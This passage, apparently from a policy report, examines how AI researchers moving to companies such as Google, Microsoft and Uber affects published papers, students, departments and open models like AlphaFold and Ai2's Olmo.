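| | Akcigit and colleagues | Miserocchi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who moved | University researchers who left for any employer outside higher education | Computer scientists who joined one of six large technology firms |
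| Compared with | People who changed universities | People who took tenure-track jobs |
| Papers counted | Academic papers of all kinds | Papers at computer science conferences |
| Papers before the move, per year | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| Fall after three years | 64% | 52% |
| Fall after five years | Not estimated | 57% |

Allowing for their different definitions, the studies agree more than their headline numbers suggest. The smaller fall in publishing at the six firms makes sense because those firms run research laboratories, while some of the people Akcigit and colleagues followed took jobs with no research in them. Joining a large corporate laboratory may therefore reduce a researcher's published output less than joining an ordinary company does, which gives some support to the companies' defenders.

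The weakest part of the second study is its assumption that the two groups would have continued on similar paths. Before the move, their output of non-AI papers had followed similar paths, but the people who later joined the six firms were increasing their output of AI papers faster. The 46% fall in AI papers is therefore less certain than the 65% fall in other papers.

### How many papers are missing

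Miserocchi and colleagues estimate that 1,050 AI papers and 1,978 other computer science papers go unpublished each year because researchers choose the six firms over academic posts. They present this as a rough calculation and don't show the steps, but readers can reconstruct it from their tables.

Five years after joining a company, the average researcher publishes 0.099 fewer AI papers and 0.183 fewer other papers each year. Dividing the total losses of 1,050 AI papers and 1,978 other papers by these figures gives about 10,600 and 10,800 people. Given rounding, these results are close enough to suggest that the team multiplied the yearly loss per person by roughly 10,700 researchers.

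Miserocchi and colleagues note that the total could be too high, because researchers may have published more than usual just before the move to attract an offer, and their output would then have dropped back anyway. The total could also be too low. If the rising output reflected real growth in ability, the movers would have pulled further ahead of their academic peers if they had stayed.

The reconstruction also applies the fifth-year loss to everybody, although the loss is much smaller at first. If the 10,700 people were spread evenly over their first six years at their firms, the total would be closer to 770 AI papers and 1,470 others. If most of them had joined long before, the published figures would be about right.

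Joint authorship matters more, because the calculation counts papers per person. A paper that five movers would have written together counts five times. Accepted papers by first-time authors at ICLR averaged about five authors. When only one of the five has moved, the other four may write the paper without them. Unless the team corrected for this, the estimate measures lost contributions to papers, and the number of distinct papers lost must be smaller.

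The calculation is also based on the assumption that every mover would otherwise have published as much as someone in a tenure-track job. Few recent PhD graduates get such a job. If the six firms had not hired them, many movers would probably have joined another company and published little there.

Other omissions make the total too low. It covers six firms, so it leaves out everyone who went to OpenAI, Anthropic or the thousands of smaller companies that employ most computer scientists in industry. It also leaves out papers that students and colleagues would have written with the movers' help.

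The estimate is good evidence that the loss is at least hundreds of papers a year, but weak evidence for any particular number. It already accounts for the papers that researchers publish after joining companies.

### What a count of papers leaves out

A fall in the number of papers would matter less if the lost papers were mostly unimportant, and there is some evidence for this in AI. Miserocchi and colleagues looked at papers in the top tenth of all cited papers by citations over three years. Before moving to one of the six firms, a researcher had a 0.8% chance of publishing such an AI paper in a given year. Five years after the move, the chance was about 0.4 percentage points higher than the comparison implies, an increase of half. In other areas of computer science, the chance started at 1.5% and was 0.4 points lower than the comparison implies.

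These effects are small in absolute terms. Applied to the same 10,700 people, the gain in AI comes to about 40 more researchers a year with a highly cited paper. The estimate varies from year to year and is too small to distinguish from zero three years after the move. Over the same period, movers became about 11 points less likely to publish anything that other papers cite. So a few movers influence public AI research more than they would have at a university, while many others stop contributing to it.

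It's unclear how much of the gain in citations reflects better research. Company researchers have more compute and data, which should improve their work, but they also have many colleagues who may cite them, and a famous employer attracts attention. Miserocchi and colleagues plan to check whether citations from inside the firms explain the result. Companies may also choose to publish their most impressive work, which would raise the share of highly cited papers without improving the research.

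The number of papers doesn't fully measure their value. Google's transformer paper alone gave the public more than hundreds of ordinary papers did. But nobody knew in advance which paper would be so valuable, and a field that publishes fewer attempts will probably publish fewer surprising results.

Patents also make information public. An inventor must describe an invention well enough for a skilled person to reproduce it, and patent offices normally publish applications after 18 months. But the owner can forbid others to make or sell the invention for up to 20 years, and American law allows only a very narrow exception for research. A patent therefore adds little that other researchers may freely use until it expires or the owner grants a free licence.

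The more serious omission is that neither study counts software or model weights, although Google's TensorFlow and Facebook's PyTorch have probably been more useful to academic researchers than most papers. Both studies would count a researcher who stops writing papers to work on a free tool as a pure loss.

*Towards Industrial Convergence* (Houssard, 2025) compares how academics and company researchers treat papers and code, using about 9,000 papers from a website that linked AI papers to their code. Houssard found that both groups produce papers and code, but under different norms. Academic careers depend on papers, so academics often write code only to get a paper accepted. He cites studies from many fields which found that academics' code was badly maintained and often didn't work. In companies, people get credit for writing good software, so a programmer who moves to one might write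 fewer papers and better public code.

How often this happens is unknown. Houssard's sample includes only papers that already had public code, so it can't show how much code companies keep to themselves. Nobody seems to have tracked individual researchers' code and model releases across a job change, as the two studies did with their papers. For now, the fall in papers is the best available measure of what movers withhold, though it overstates the loss for those who went on to build free tools.

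### Novelty and the choice of topics

Moving to a company may change the kind of research people do as well as the amount. Jurowetzki and colleagues matched researchers who moved to industry with similar ones who stayed in academia, and found that the movers' citations rose after the move and then declined. *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (2025), by two members of that team and new co-authors, uses a larger database and reports that movers' work tends to become less novel and have less impact.

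This is compatible with the finding that highly cited AI papers become more likely, because a person's average citations can fall while their chance of an occasional highly cited paper rises. The studies also cover different employers. Jurowetzki and colleagues include industry as a whole, while Miserocchi and colleagues include only six firms with strong laboratories.

A decline after the move could also result from whom companies hire rather than the move itself. Schneier on Security's *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* describes a 2025 paper, apparently the same one, in which highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry the following year than ten-year veterans with average citations. Many people recruited at a high point will do less well afterwards, wherever they work. Matching movers with stayers who were equally successful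 at the time should remove most of this effect, but only if the match is close, and there are few possible matches for researchers at the very top.

*The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (Liang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) compares papers instead of people. Papers written entirely by company researchers were more likely to be highly cited and to introduce record-setting models, while papers written entirely by academics were more likely to be unconventional. These differences remained after adjusting for subfield, team size, seniority and prestige.

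This fits the model in which companies direct research towards a goal and universities let researchers explore freely. But it compares two groups of papers at a given time, so it can't establish that moving makes a person less original. Conventional researchers may be more inclined to join companies. Only evidence on people who moved addresses that possibility, and the 2025 paper also suggests that researchers become less original after moving.

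Teams that mix academics and company researchers don't seem to combine the strengths of both. Liang and colleagues found that these teams look more like company teams and lack the novelty of academic ones. Using different data, Houssard found that purely academic teams still wrote most of the papers and that company researchers appeared mainly in mixed teams. He also found that mixed teams chose questions and working practices close to industry's, and were more successful with both papers and code. If company partners cause academics to work this way, some of the loss of novelty happens among people who never leave their universities. But academics who already share industry's interests may be the ones who seek out company partners, and neither study can fully separate the two explanations.

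The topics that lose most public research are outside the core of AI. Miserocchi and colleagues sorted papers by conference and estimated the change five years after a move:

| Area | Papers per person per year before the move | Change after five years |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.21 | −46% |
| Computing infrastructure, such as databases and networks | 0.12 | −56% |
| Software and physical systems, including robotics | 0.10 | −77% |
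| Security, computational biology, human-computer interaction and related fields | 0.04 | −87% |

The last row has the largest percentage but the smallest number of papers. Software and infrastructure lost about twice as many papers per person as security and related fields. A shortage in security is still worrying, because companies' AI systems hold more and more personal data.

Within AI, the fall was smallest in natural language processing, the field that produced today's chatbots. Miserocchi and colleagues suggest that firms may publish less of everything because they keep results private, and may redirect researchers to areas where the firms' own data and computers give them an edge. The general fall points to secrecy, while the smaller fall in language research looks more like redirection.

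Houssard's review of earlier work describes a narrowing across AI research, in which papers with company authors concentrate on a limited number of tasks and methods. Companies choosing the problems could explain this, but so could a few methods working much better than the rest, which would lead academics to converge on them too. The decline in unrelated fields such as robotics is better evidence that hiring itself changes the mix of research, because it comes from comparing people before and after they move.

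### Company publication rules

Almost all of this evidence comes from a period when the big laboratories were unusually open. Both studies of movers include job changes only up to 2018, because they needed several years of records after each move. The companies these researchers joined were publishing many of their most important ideas at the time.

Since then, some companies have become more secretive. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) left out the model's size, dataset construction and training method, citing competition and safety. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and that researchers had to persuade several staff members before they could publish.

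A six-month delay would make papers less useful without reducing their number in the long run, because AI changes quickly and the company would have moved on by the time a method appeared. Approval rules can have a larger effect. A researcher who expects a refusal may never write the paper, and outsiders can't count unwritten papers. The dispute at Google over Timnit Gebru's paper is well known because she spoke about it publicly, but there is no similar public record of papers that are withdrawn quietly.

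Paper counts also don't measure how much detail each paper includes. The GPT-4 report would count as one publication, the same as a paper with enough information for readers to rebuild the system. If companies keep publishing but leave out important details, estimates of missing papers will understate the loss to public research.

Some secrecy is legitimate. A full account of how to find and exploit software flaws with AI could help criminals, and a university researcher might withhold it too. Competitive secrecy is different because its purpose is to stop others from using the result.

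It is reasonable to expect someone who joins an AI company in 2026 to publish less than the studies estimate, though no comparable study covers the years since 2018. Competition for talent, however, encourages companies to allow more publishing, because many researchers want to publish and those with several offers can ask for permission as a condition of joining. Small companies that need to attract people may also allow more publishing than established ones.

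### The AlphaFold team

Researchers can stop contributing to public science without changing employer, as happened at Google DeepMind in 2026. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shape of proteins, which biologists previously determined through slow, expensive experiments. DeepMind published the method and code of AlphaFold 2 in 2021. With the European Bioinformatics Institute, it also set up a free database that grew to more than 200 million predicted structures, according to 字母榜's *哈萨比斯过河拆桥* (2026).

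In late July 2026 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had broken up its AlphaFold team. Most of the original paper's authors had received new assignments over the previous year, according to the summary in 凤凰网科技's *专注Gemini 谷歌解散AI系统AlphaFold团队* (2026). Some went to projects based on Gemini, Google's general AI model, and others to enzyme design, nuclear fusion or genomics. A few joined Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery company also owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Nearly a quarter of the authors who had worked full-time at DeepMind had left the company.

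John Jumper, who had led the work on AlphaFold, and his colleague Jonas Adler spent part of 2026 on a team trying to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI in AI coding. Both then left for Anthropic, as did a third AlphaFold researcher, Alexander Pritzel. This suggests that the important change in Jumper's public output may have come before his widely reported resignation, when his employer moved him from proteins to programming.

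Neither of the large studies would have recorded that change, because payroll records and professional profiles show where a person works, and the reassigned researchers still worked for Alphabet. In the Aghion model's terms, they had accepted the company's right to choose their problems when they joined. For years Alphabet chose a problem whose solution it was willing to give away, and then its priorities changed.

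Reports differ on how much DeepMind's science team has changed direction. In 凤凰网科技's summary, Pushmeet Kohli, who leads DeepMind's science work, says that for nine years each project centred on one major scientific challenge, but that DeepMind will now build Gemini-based systems to help scientists and eventually automate parts of research. 爱范儿 reports that he denied the team had changed direction, with proteins, genomics and enzymes all still under study. Both accounts could be true if the subjects remain and the way of organising the work is new. The headline *Google shuts down its Nobel-prize winning AlphaFold project* (Moon, 2026) goes further than the reported facts, which concern the team and not the database or the published code.

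Some scientists see little to regret in the AlphaFold breakup. Randolph explains in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* (Scientific American, that August) that AlphaFold had largely done what DeepMind built it to do, and that researchers elsewhere were already carrying the work forward. On this view, keeping a strong team on a mostly solved problem would have been a waste. Its members might do more good in genomics or fusion, and a Gemini-based research assistant could help far more scientists than any single project. What Google releases will determine whether the public can build on that assistant or only use it on Google's terms.

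AlphaFold is therefore a better example of companies' power to redirect research than of a proven loss. It is also one of the strongest arguments for company research, since a corporate team solved a problem that had occupied biologists for fifty years and gave away the results. Outside researchers can continue the work because DeepMind released so much. It was more restrictive with AlphaFold 3, which it published in May 2024 without the code. After scientists protested, it released the code that November for non-commercial use and gave academics the weights on request.

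## What happens to students and departments after a professor leaves

Studies of researchers who move to companies measure the drop in those researchers' own papers. But professors also supervise doctoral students, teach, win grants and keep a laboratory's software working. When that work stops, the effects may appear years later in the careers of people who never changed jobs. The best evidence on those effects comes from companies founded by former students, and it suggests a modest loss. Universities may be able to avoid that loss by hiring a replacement of similar standing.

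### Losses missing from the mover's record

A doctoral student usually works on a problem chosen with the supervisor, and often depends on the supervisor's data, equipment and money. If the supervisor leaves for a company, the student may go too, as Krizhevsky and Sutskever went to Google with Hinton. Otherwise the student has to find another supervisor, who may know little about the topic, or start again on a new topic. Future students may also miss out on an advanced course if the professor was the only person in the department able to teach it.

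Universities usually receive research grants for a project with a named leader. If that person leaves, the university has to either persuade the funder to accept somebody else or give up the money, which may pay for students and technicians. The lab's software also deteriorates, but more slowly. Students write much of it and then graduate, so a permanent member of the lab has to make sure each generation hands it on to the next.

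### Start-ups as a measure of teaching

What a professor passes on is hard to measure, so Gofman and Jin's *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* (2022) looks at one visible result, whether graduates went on to found AI companies. Their 2024 version in the *Journal of Finance* has the same main findings.

They had to build their own list of departures. They searched LinkedIn for AI professors, using job titles and the names of 7,650 reviewers and committee members from three leading AI conferences. Removing adjuncts and others who had never held a tenured or tenure-track post left 4,086 profiles. Among these, they found 211 professors at North American universities who had joined or founded a company between 2004 and 2018. Of the 211, 149 took company jobs and 62 founded AI start-ups, and 70 kept a university post.

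The true number is probably higher, since the LinkedIn sample covered an average of 71% of the AI professors at four universities where it was checked. Gofman and Jin presented an early version at a Stanford workshop in October 2019, and *Measurement in AI Policy* (Mishra, Clark and Perrault, 2020) summarised it. That version counted 221 departures, but the difference of ten matters much less than the professors the search missed.

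Departures rose from one in 2004 to 40 in 2018, and the professors who left became more prominent. At universities that lost someone, those who left accounted for around 5% of AI professors' citations between 2005 and 2011, and almost 19% in 2018. Google hired 22 of the 211 professors who left, Amazon 16 and Microsoft 12, together less than a quarter of the total. The study measures the effects of departures to companies of any size.

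To estimate the effect on students, Gofman and Jin took 504 AI founders who had graduated from 84 universities between 2010 and 2018. For each university, they calculated the share of AI professors who left each year and averaged it over the years before a class graduated. They then fitted this equation:

*ln(1 + founders) = β × share who left + university effect + year effect + ranking effect + error*

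"Founders" means members of a graduating class who later started an AI company. The university effect accounts for lasting advantages, such as Stanford's closeness to investors, and the year effect accounts for changes that affected all universities. So *β* depends on whether a university produced fewer AI founders than usual after losing more professors than usual, compared with other universities at the same time.

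For tenured professors leaving in the six years before graduation, *β* was about −2.6. Gofman and Jin translate this into a 5% drop in founders when the share who left rises by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation. The 5% applies to one plus the number of founders, because many classes have no founders and the logarithm of zero is undefined. The drop is about 13% of the average number of founders. The 2019 presentation, which used a smaller sample, also gave 13%, so the effect may not have shrunk as much as the two headline numbers suggest.

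The average university in the sample had seven AI professors and produced two AI founders every three years. If one of the seven left a tenured post, the equation implies that the next six graduating classes would produce about 0.6 fewer founders than the roughly four they would have produced otherwise.

Graduates who did found AI companies also raised less money. The percentages below are again for a rise of one standard deviation in the share who left:

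| Who left, and when | AI founders among graduates | Early funding of their start-ups |
|---|---|---|
| Tenured professors, 4 to 6 years before graduation | Fewer | 20% less |
| Tenured professors, 1 to 3 years before graduation | No clear change | 17% less |
| Untenured professors, in either period | No clear change | No clear change |

The 20% amounts to $1.66 million for an average AI start-up, which seems too much for lost teaching alone to explain. The direction of the effect is more believable than its size, since one standard deviation in that row is equivalent to a single professor leaving a faculty of 28, and only 276 start-ups had usable funding data.

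The losses were greatest when the departing professor worked on deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, or had tenure at one of the ten top-ranked computer science departments. The losses were clear for founders with master's degrees and doctorates but not for those with only a bachelor's degree. This is what one would expect if students were missing advanced knowledge, since undergraduates mostly take basic courses that many people can teach.

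Gofman and Jin tested other explanations for the drop in student start-ups. The number of new doctoral students with prestigious fellowships did not fall after departures, which suggests that talented students were not avoiding universities that had lost star professors. A local slump is an unlikely cause because the same universities produced as many founders of other software companies as before, and 87% of the AI founders set up in a different city from their university. Professors also do not appear to have hired the would-be founders into their own start-ups, since student start-ups were no rarer when those companies had raised more money.

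Another explanation is harder to rule out: companies may have become more interested in a particular university's AI graduates as well as its professors. Its students would then have founded fewer companies because they had better job offers, not because they knew less. Gofman and Jin doubt this because companies would be unlikely to take four to six years to move from hiring professors to hiring students. But an AI group that a professor sets up in a company may take several years to grow, which could explain the delay.

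Gofman and Jin read the stronger effect of earlier departures as a sign that students suffered most when they never met the professor. That explanation fits master's students, who stay a year or two. But a doctorate often takes five years or more, so a professor who left four years before a doctoral student graduated may well have been that student's supervisor. Part of the loss among doctoral students could therefore come from interrupted supervision.

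Start-up founding is only an indirect measure of the effect on public research, since a graduate who publishes papers or maintains free software instead of founding a company counts as a loss in this study. Nobody seems to have tracked whether the doctoral students of departed AI professors finished, changed topic or published less.

### When the university hires a replacement

Defenders of company hiring argue that each departure opens a post for somebody else. Follow-up results in *The AI brain drain* (Gofman, 2021) partly support them. When a professor left completely and the university hired someone with similar credentials, there was no measurable effect on students' start-ups. The harm was greater when the replacement came from a lower-ranked university or did not have tenure. Students may therefore lose out for a while even when the opening gives a young scholar a career. Neither result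 appears in the main text of the 2022 manuscript, so both deserve less weight than the other findings.

If a department hires a replacement with similar credentials from another university, the vacancy moves to that university. The first department will look unharmed, while the loss passes down to one that can't compete for a replacement.

The best-known case of recovery is at Carnegie Mellon University. In February 2015 the university announced that the ride-hailing company Uber would work with its National Robotics Engineering Center on mapping and self-driving technology (Carnegie Mellon University, 2015). Within months Uber had hired about 40 of the centre's staff. Fortune (2015), citing the Wall Street Journal, listed six principal investigators, who lead funded projects, and 34 engineers. The centre had employed more than 100 people, according to the Tribune-Review, a Pittsburgh newspaper.

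The damage to grants was immediate. Higher Ed Dive reported that the centre lost its director, key programme directors and more than $10 million in research funding. According to The Robot Report, it had no senior staff to oversee federal grants and $13 million in contracts. Andrew Moore, the dean of computer science, described three difficult weeks of working out how to continue the research.

A year after the departures, Carnegie Mellon said that the centre was thriving, though Moore still spoke of an "Uber crisis" (Fontaine, *CMU robotics center rebuilding staff after 'Uber crisis'*). The losses had been a significant blow to research but had not forced the centre to abandon any of it, according to Government Technology's *Carnegie Mellon Robotics Department Rebuilds After Staff Exodus to Uber*. Uber had also given the university $5.5 million for a robotics chair and three fellowships,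 which Kokalitcheva (2015) thought might be an attempt to make amends. Reuters' *One Year After Announcing Pact, the Uber-Carnegie Mellon Partnership Is Stalled* (2016) found that the two had not collaborated on a single project under their partnership.

This recovery suggests that a research group can lose many of its staff without being crippled for years. The evidence is less convincing because only the university assessed the recovery, and Carnegie Mellon had sponsors to reassure. The centre was also unusually easy to rebuild because most of the people it lost were engineers and technicians, whom it could replace by hiring, and it belonged to one of the leading robotics programmes in the United States. A small department that loses the only supervisor of five doctoral students can't recover the same way.

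### Part-time professors and empty posts

Professors with joint appointments might seem to do less harm than those who leave, because they can bring back knowledge of methods that companies don't publish and help students find jobs. When asked about absent professors at Stanford's business school, spokeswoman Kristin Harlan told Business Insider that industry connections complement the school's mission, The News International reports.

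Gofman found that part-time departures did more damage to students' start-ups than complete ones, even though industry contacts ought to help most there. He suggests that part-time professors have less time for students, while the university can't hire a full-time replacement because the post is still occupied. He also notes that the most prominent professors are the most likely to keep a university affiliation. Some of the difference may therefore reflect their prominence, and their complete departure might have done even more damage.

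Leave creates a similar but temporary problem. Stanford allows tenured professors two years of unpaid leave in every seven to work in the private sector. Two years is a large part of a doctorate. A university that expects the professor back also has no reason to look for a permanent successor. If the professor resigns instead of returning, the search begins only then, and the post could easily stay empty for three years.

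The number of vacant AI faculty posts is unknown. 张 warns of vacancies but gives no count. In the same article, Berkeley professor Gonzalez calls the knock-on effects of this year's departures far more serious than most people realise. In a rough count in 2026, cited by 爱范儿, The Atlantic found more than 80 current or former professors at four leading AI companies. That total includes people who still teach and people who left long ago, whose posts may since have been filled.

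More new AI PhDs are graduating and more are staying in academia, which should make junior posts easier to fill. New PhDs can take over courses quickly, but they can't immediately replace a senior supervisor's experience, which is consistent with Gofman's finding about untenured replacements. The effect of the 2026 departures won't be visible in graduation figures until around 2030.

### Discouraged students

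Replacing professors who leave also depends on enough young people wanting an academic career. *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026) reports on a survey of 268 graduate students and postdocs in mathematics at nearly 60 institutions, which three MIT researchers, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, published in October 2026. About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months, and 9% said it had risen.

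Most of them seem discouraged by what AI can do, rather than tempted by company offers. Romero reports that 77% felt less motivated to do research, while 10% felt more motivated, and that 76% expected it to become harder to get a tenured job. If AI solved a problem they were working on, 86 people said they would be "very unhappy" and six said "very happy". More than half would rather leave the field than spend their careers explaining proofs that machines had found, according to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026). A professor like Jacob Tsimerman, who won a major prize and then took a job at OpenAI, is in a very different position.

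A student who gives up on an academic career because a machine can prove theorems would probably have done so even if companies had hired no professors. Counting that student as a loss caused by recruitment would overstate the harm, and higher university salaries would do little to keep them. But recruitment and discouragement can make each other worse. If fewer students want academic careers, universities will find it harder to replace the professors companies hire.

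Nearly 70% of respondents worried that funding for basic mathematics was moving to private AI companies. One thought a university manager would easily choose $2,000 worth of AI use for a professor over a postdoc who costs $40,000 a year. If managers do reason this way, universities will choose to leave some posts empty, and a count of vacancies would not include them.

The survey probably exaggerates how many people will leave. It began as a questionnaire within one department and spread from there, so people who were worried about AI may have been more likely to answer. Respondents reported a change in their chances of staying, so someone whose chance fell from 95% to 90% counts the same as someone who has decided to quit. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* drew on interviews with over 20 mathematicians in the summer of 2026,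 from incoming graduate students to prominent professors, and found many of them optimistic. But the survey came before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, which may have discouraged more people. The survey also doesn't show whether doctoral students in AI feel the same as those in mathematics.

Some respondents described losses unrelated to departures. DeepTech reports that supervisors often told doctoral students who came to them with questions to ask the AI. Others had been asked by professors to check AI-generated proofs. Several had become reluctant to discuss unfinished work at conferences, or to end a paper with ideas for further research, in case someone with a better model did it first. One visitor agreed to work on a group's problem without AI, but a few days later emailed the group's leader a complete AI-generated proof.

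## What happens to open models when their builders are hired

A company that hires the builders of an open AI model can't withdraw the model, because anyone may keep a copy they have downloaded. But language models go out of date quickly, so the public depends on someone to keep building new ones. In 2026 Microsoft hired much of the team behind Olmo, one of the most open model families, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle. Ai2 has kept training models since then, but they have been smaller so far, and the largest open models now come from companies.

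### Why researchers want more than the weights

Most open models are open-weight, which means that anyone can download the trained parameters but the developer may keep the training data and code secret. The developer of a fully open model also releases the data, code and evaluation tools so that others can reproduce it. Open weights let people run a model, adapt it and test its behaviour, and they make users less dependent on any single provider, as Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) acknowledges. But the weights are rarely enough to explain a model's behaviour, because much of it comes from the training data.

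Full openness, which includes releasing the training text, lets researchers explain some of a model's behavior. OlmoTrace, which Ai2 (2025) added to its public demo that April, searches trillions of words and word fragments of training text while a user waits, and shows the documents that match what the model has just written. A reader can then check whether the model copied a passage or combined several. Yuan He, then at Oxford, used Olmo to study how the number of times a name appears in the training text makes a model treat equivalent facts differently, which required access to that text to count the names.

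Secret training data can also spoil experiments without anyone noticing. Many researchers use open-weight models to test new methods of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes cases where the model's earlier training data included the test questions. Meaningless rewards then worked as well as real ones, apparently because the model was recalling the answers. To avoid this, the Olmo team removed questions from its reinforcement learning data if they overlapped with the earlier training data, and published both datasets so that others could check.

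Developers of fully open models usually also release checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals during training. Researchers can use them to study when a model acquires or loses a piece of knowledge, one of the uses listed in *A tour of data, eval, and scaling language models with Olmo* (Heineman, 2026). They can also change one thing and resume training from any checkpoint, which is close to a controlled experiment.

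The most demanding test of openness is whether outsiders can repeat the training. In autumn 2026 Google announced that it had recreated the training run of the smaller Olmo 3 model with its own software and chips, as Ai2 reported in October. This is good evidence that the published recipe is complete, but weaker evidence that academics benefit in the same way, since few university groups could afford to repeat the run.

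### What it takes to build one

Ai2 released Olmo 3 on 20 November 2025, in versions with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, along with the training text, code, checkpoints and training logs. Three weeks later Ai2's paper *Olmo 3* introduced an improved version, Olmo 3.1, which had gone through another 21 days of reinforcement learning on 224 chips. It scored 78% on problems from a 2025 American mathematics competition, against 71% for a Qwen model of the same size from the Chinese company Alibaba. On graduate-level science questions it scored 58%, against 67% for the Qwen model. Both comparisons come from Ai2's own tests. Ai2 had used about a sixth as much training text as Alibaba. Neither model came close to the best closed models.

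The final training of Olmo 3 was cheap by the industry's standards. Ettinger and colleagues report that it took 56 days on 1,024 chips, which would cost $2.75 million at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. This leaves out salaries and most of the experiments that led to the recipe. Ai2 estimates in *Open by design* (2026) that exploratory work takes up 82% of a training effort in some cases. If that share applied to Olmo 3, the total computing bill would have been around $15 million, still within reach of a large foundation.

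Experienced people are harder to find than $15 million. Pretraining, the first and most expensive stage, in which a model learns from a very large body of text, took about 45 days for the larger Olmo 3, and a bad choice of data or settings can waste weeks. Teams therefore test their choices on small models, but these often do no better than chance on the tests that matter, so their results may not predict how a large model will perform. Ettinger and colleagues built a set of tests to show which small-scale results carry over. They developed the recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer, then quickly applied it to the 32-billion version.

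The later stages depend even more on experience. Ettinger and colleagues write that the theory of post-training, which turns a pretrained model into a useful assistant, is less developed, so the team ran each stage several times with different settings. The team also lost at least a day of reinforcement learning to unstable hardware. A published recipe lists the choices that worked, but includes much less of the judgement behind them. According to Axios (2026), this judgement and experience of running enormous experiments make the most sought-after researchers valuable beyond their papers and code.

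Building open models also takes skill in coordination. Nathan Lambert, who worked on post-training at Ai2, recalls in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2* that he sent 40% more internal messages than anyone else at the institute while organising two model releases. The Olmo 3 paper lists 67 authors but only 30 core contributors. A group that small can lose much of its experience when a few people leave.

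### The move to Microsoft

Ai2, which had about 200 staff, announced on 12 March 2026 that its chief executive, Ali Farhadi, was stepping down. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, reported that Sophie Lebrecht, the chief operating officer, was also leaving. Later that month, Microsoft hired Farhadi and Lebrecht, along with Hanna Hajishirzi, who co-led Olmo, and Ranjay Krishna, who led Ai2's models for images and video.

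By mid-May GeekWire had counted at least ten people who had gone from Ai2 to Microsoft. The six new names were Luca Soldaini, Kyle Lo, Dirk Groeneveld, Pete Walsh, Matt Jordan and Jake Poznanski, all among the 30 core contributors to Olmo 3. The ten joined Mustafa Suleyman's Superintelligence team at Microsoft to work on the company's own models.

Farhadi, Hajishirzi and Krishna kept their professorships at the University of Washington, according to GeekWire, so a count of professors who resigned would not include them.

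Author lists help to distinguish this loss from ordinary turnover. *OLMo* (Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first version and lists 43 authors, 19 of whom also appear on the Olmo 3 paper. The project replaced more than half of its original authors in under two years and still produced a better model, though some of the missing 24 may have stayed at Ai2 and worked on something else. But five of the people Microsoft hired appear on both papers, so Microsoft drew heavily on those who had stayed with the project while others came and went.

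Some of that experience has come back. Iz Beltagy, the second author of the 2024 paper, isn't listed on the Olmo 3 paper but returned in 2026 as research lead of the Olmo team. Noah Smith, a senior author of both papers, stayed at Ai2. Lambert left later that year but planned to keep working on open models.

### Why they left

The change at Ai2 began before Microsoft's offer, though Microsoft could provide more computing power and, presumably, more pay. Bill Hilf, who chairs Ai2's board, said in March that he and Farhadi had been discussing the transition for about six months. Those talks would have started around September 2025, two months before the Olmo 3 release and before Microsoft formed its Superintelligence team. Lambert writes that changes were clearly coming once Olmo 3 was out, and that he never got another large project started.

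Hilf blamed the cost of open research at extreme scale, which he called "extraordinary," and said such work was very hard to do inside a nonprofit. He said the board had to consider whether charitable money was best spent trying to keep pace with technology giants. Farhadi wanted to work at extreme scale.

Ai2's main funder was changing at the same time. Paul Allen, the Microsoft co-founder who started Ai2 in 2014, had left instructions for a foundation, the Fund for Science and Technology, which launched publicly in August 2025 with $3.1 billion. People with knowledge of the situation told GeekWire that the fund was replacing Ai2's overall annual budget with grants for specific proposals, and was likely to favour practical applications over building general models. Funding by proposal is difficult for a pretraining team, which needs to start planning its next model before finishing the last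 and can't promise its members another training run if the funder may reject it.

This account comes from unnamed sources. A spokesperson for the fund said that its strategies were still under development and that Ai2's work and mission remained the same. Ai2's programmes for 2026 were fully funded, so the Olmo team faced no immediate loss of funding. Expectations about funding from 2027 onward could still have influenced the team members' decisions.

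The largest grant for open models also survived. In 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia awarded Ai2 $152 million over five years, $77 million of it from Nvidia, to build open AI models for science in a project called OMAI. Hajishirzi had been one of the project's leaders, but Smith is its principal investigator. A new cluster of Nvidia chips came into use in May 2026, about two months after the first departures. But the project still needed people, and Microsoft had hired some of those best suited to run it.

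The NSF-Nvidia grant comes to about $30 million a year, roughly twice the estimated total computing bill for Olmo 3, although it must also pay for staff and for work at partner universities. The start-up Reflection agreed in 2026 to pay $150 million a month for computing power alone, so the entire grant would cover about one month of Reflection's computing. Hilf's statement is therefore convincing for the very largest models, but it doesn't explain why a nonprofit couldn't keep building models of Olmo 3's size, and Ai2 has not said that it can't.

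Most likely, the researchers' wish to work at a larger scale and their doubts about future funding had already made them less attached to Ai2, and Microsoft then gave them somewhere to go together. Farhadi would have left in any case. Without Microsoft's offers, the others might have stayed to use the new cluster, or left one by one for different companies, which would have given Ai2 more time to train successors.

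### What Ai2 has released since

Ai2 still pretrains models from scratch. In May 2026, its *Latest research* announced EMO, a model that learns to divide itself into specialised parts during pretraining. The next Olmo, which Ai2 said in October was in pretraining, has a mixture-of-experts design, which saves computing power by sending each piece of text through only some of the model's parts. On 30 November, *Introducing Olmicro* presented five new models with between 275 million and 2.7 billion parameters, along with their training data, code and 1,707 checkpoints.

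| Date | Release | Kind | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Olmo 3 | General language models, trained from scratch | 7 and 32 billion |
| December 2025 | Olmo 3.1 | Further training of Olmo 3 | Mainly 32 billion |
| March 2026 | Olmo Hybrid | Language model with a new architecture, trained from scratch | 7 billion |
| *March to May 2026* | *Departures to Microsoft* | | |
| November 2026 | Olmicro | Small language models for research, trained from scratch | 0.275 to 2.7 billion |
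| December 2026 | DR Tulu 2 | Agent that searches for and summarises information | 4 billion |

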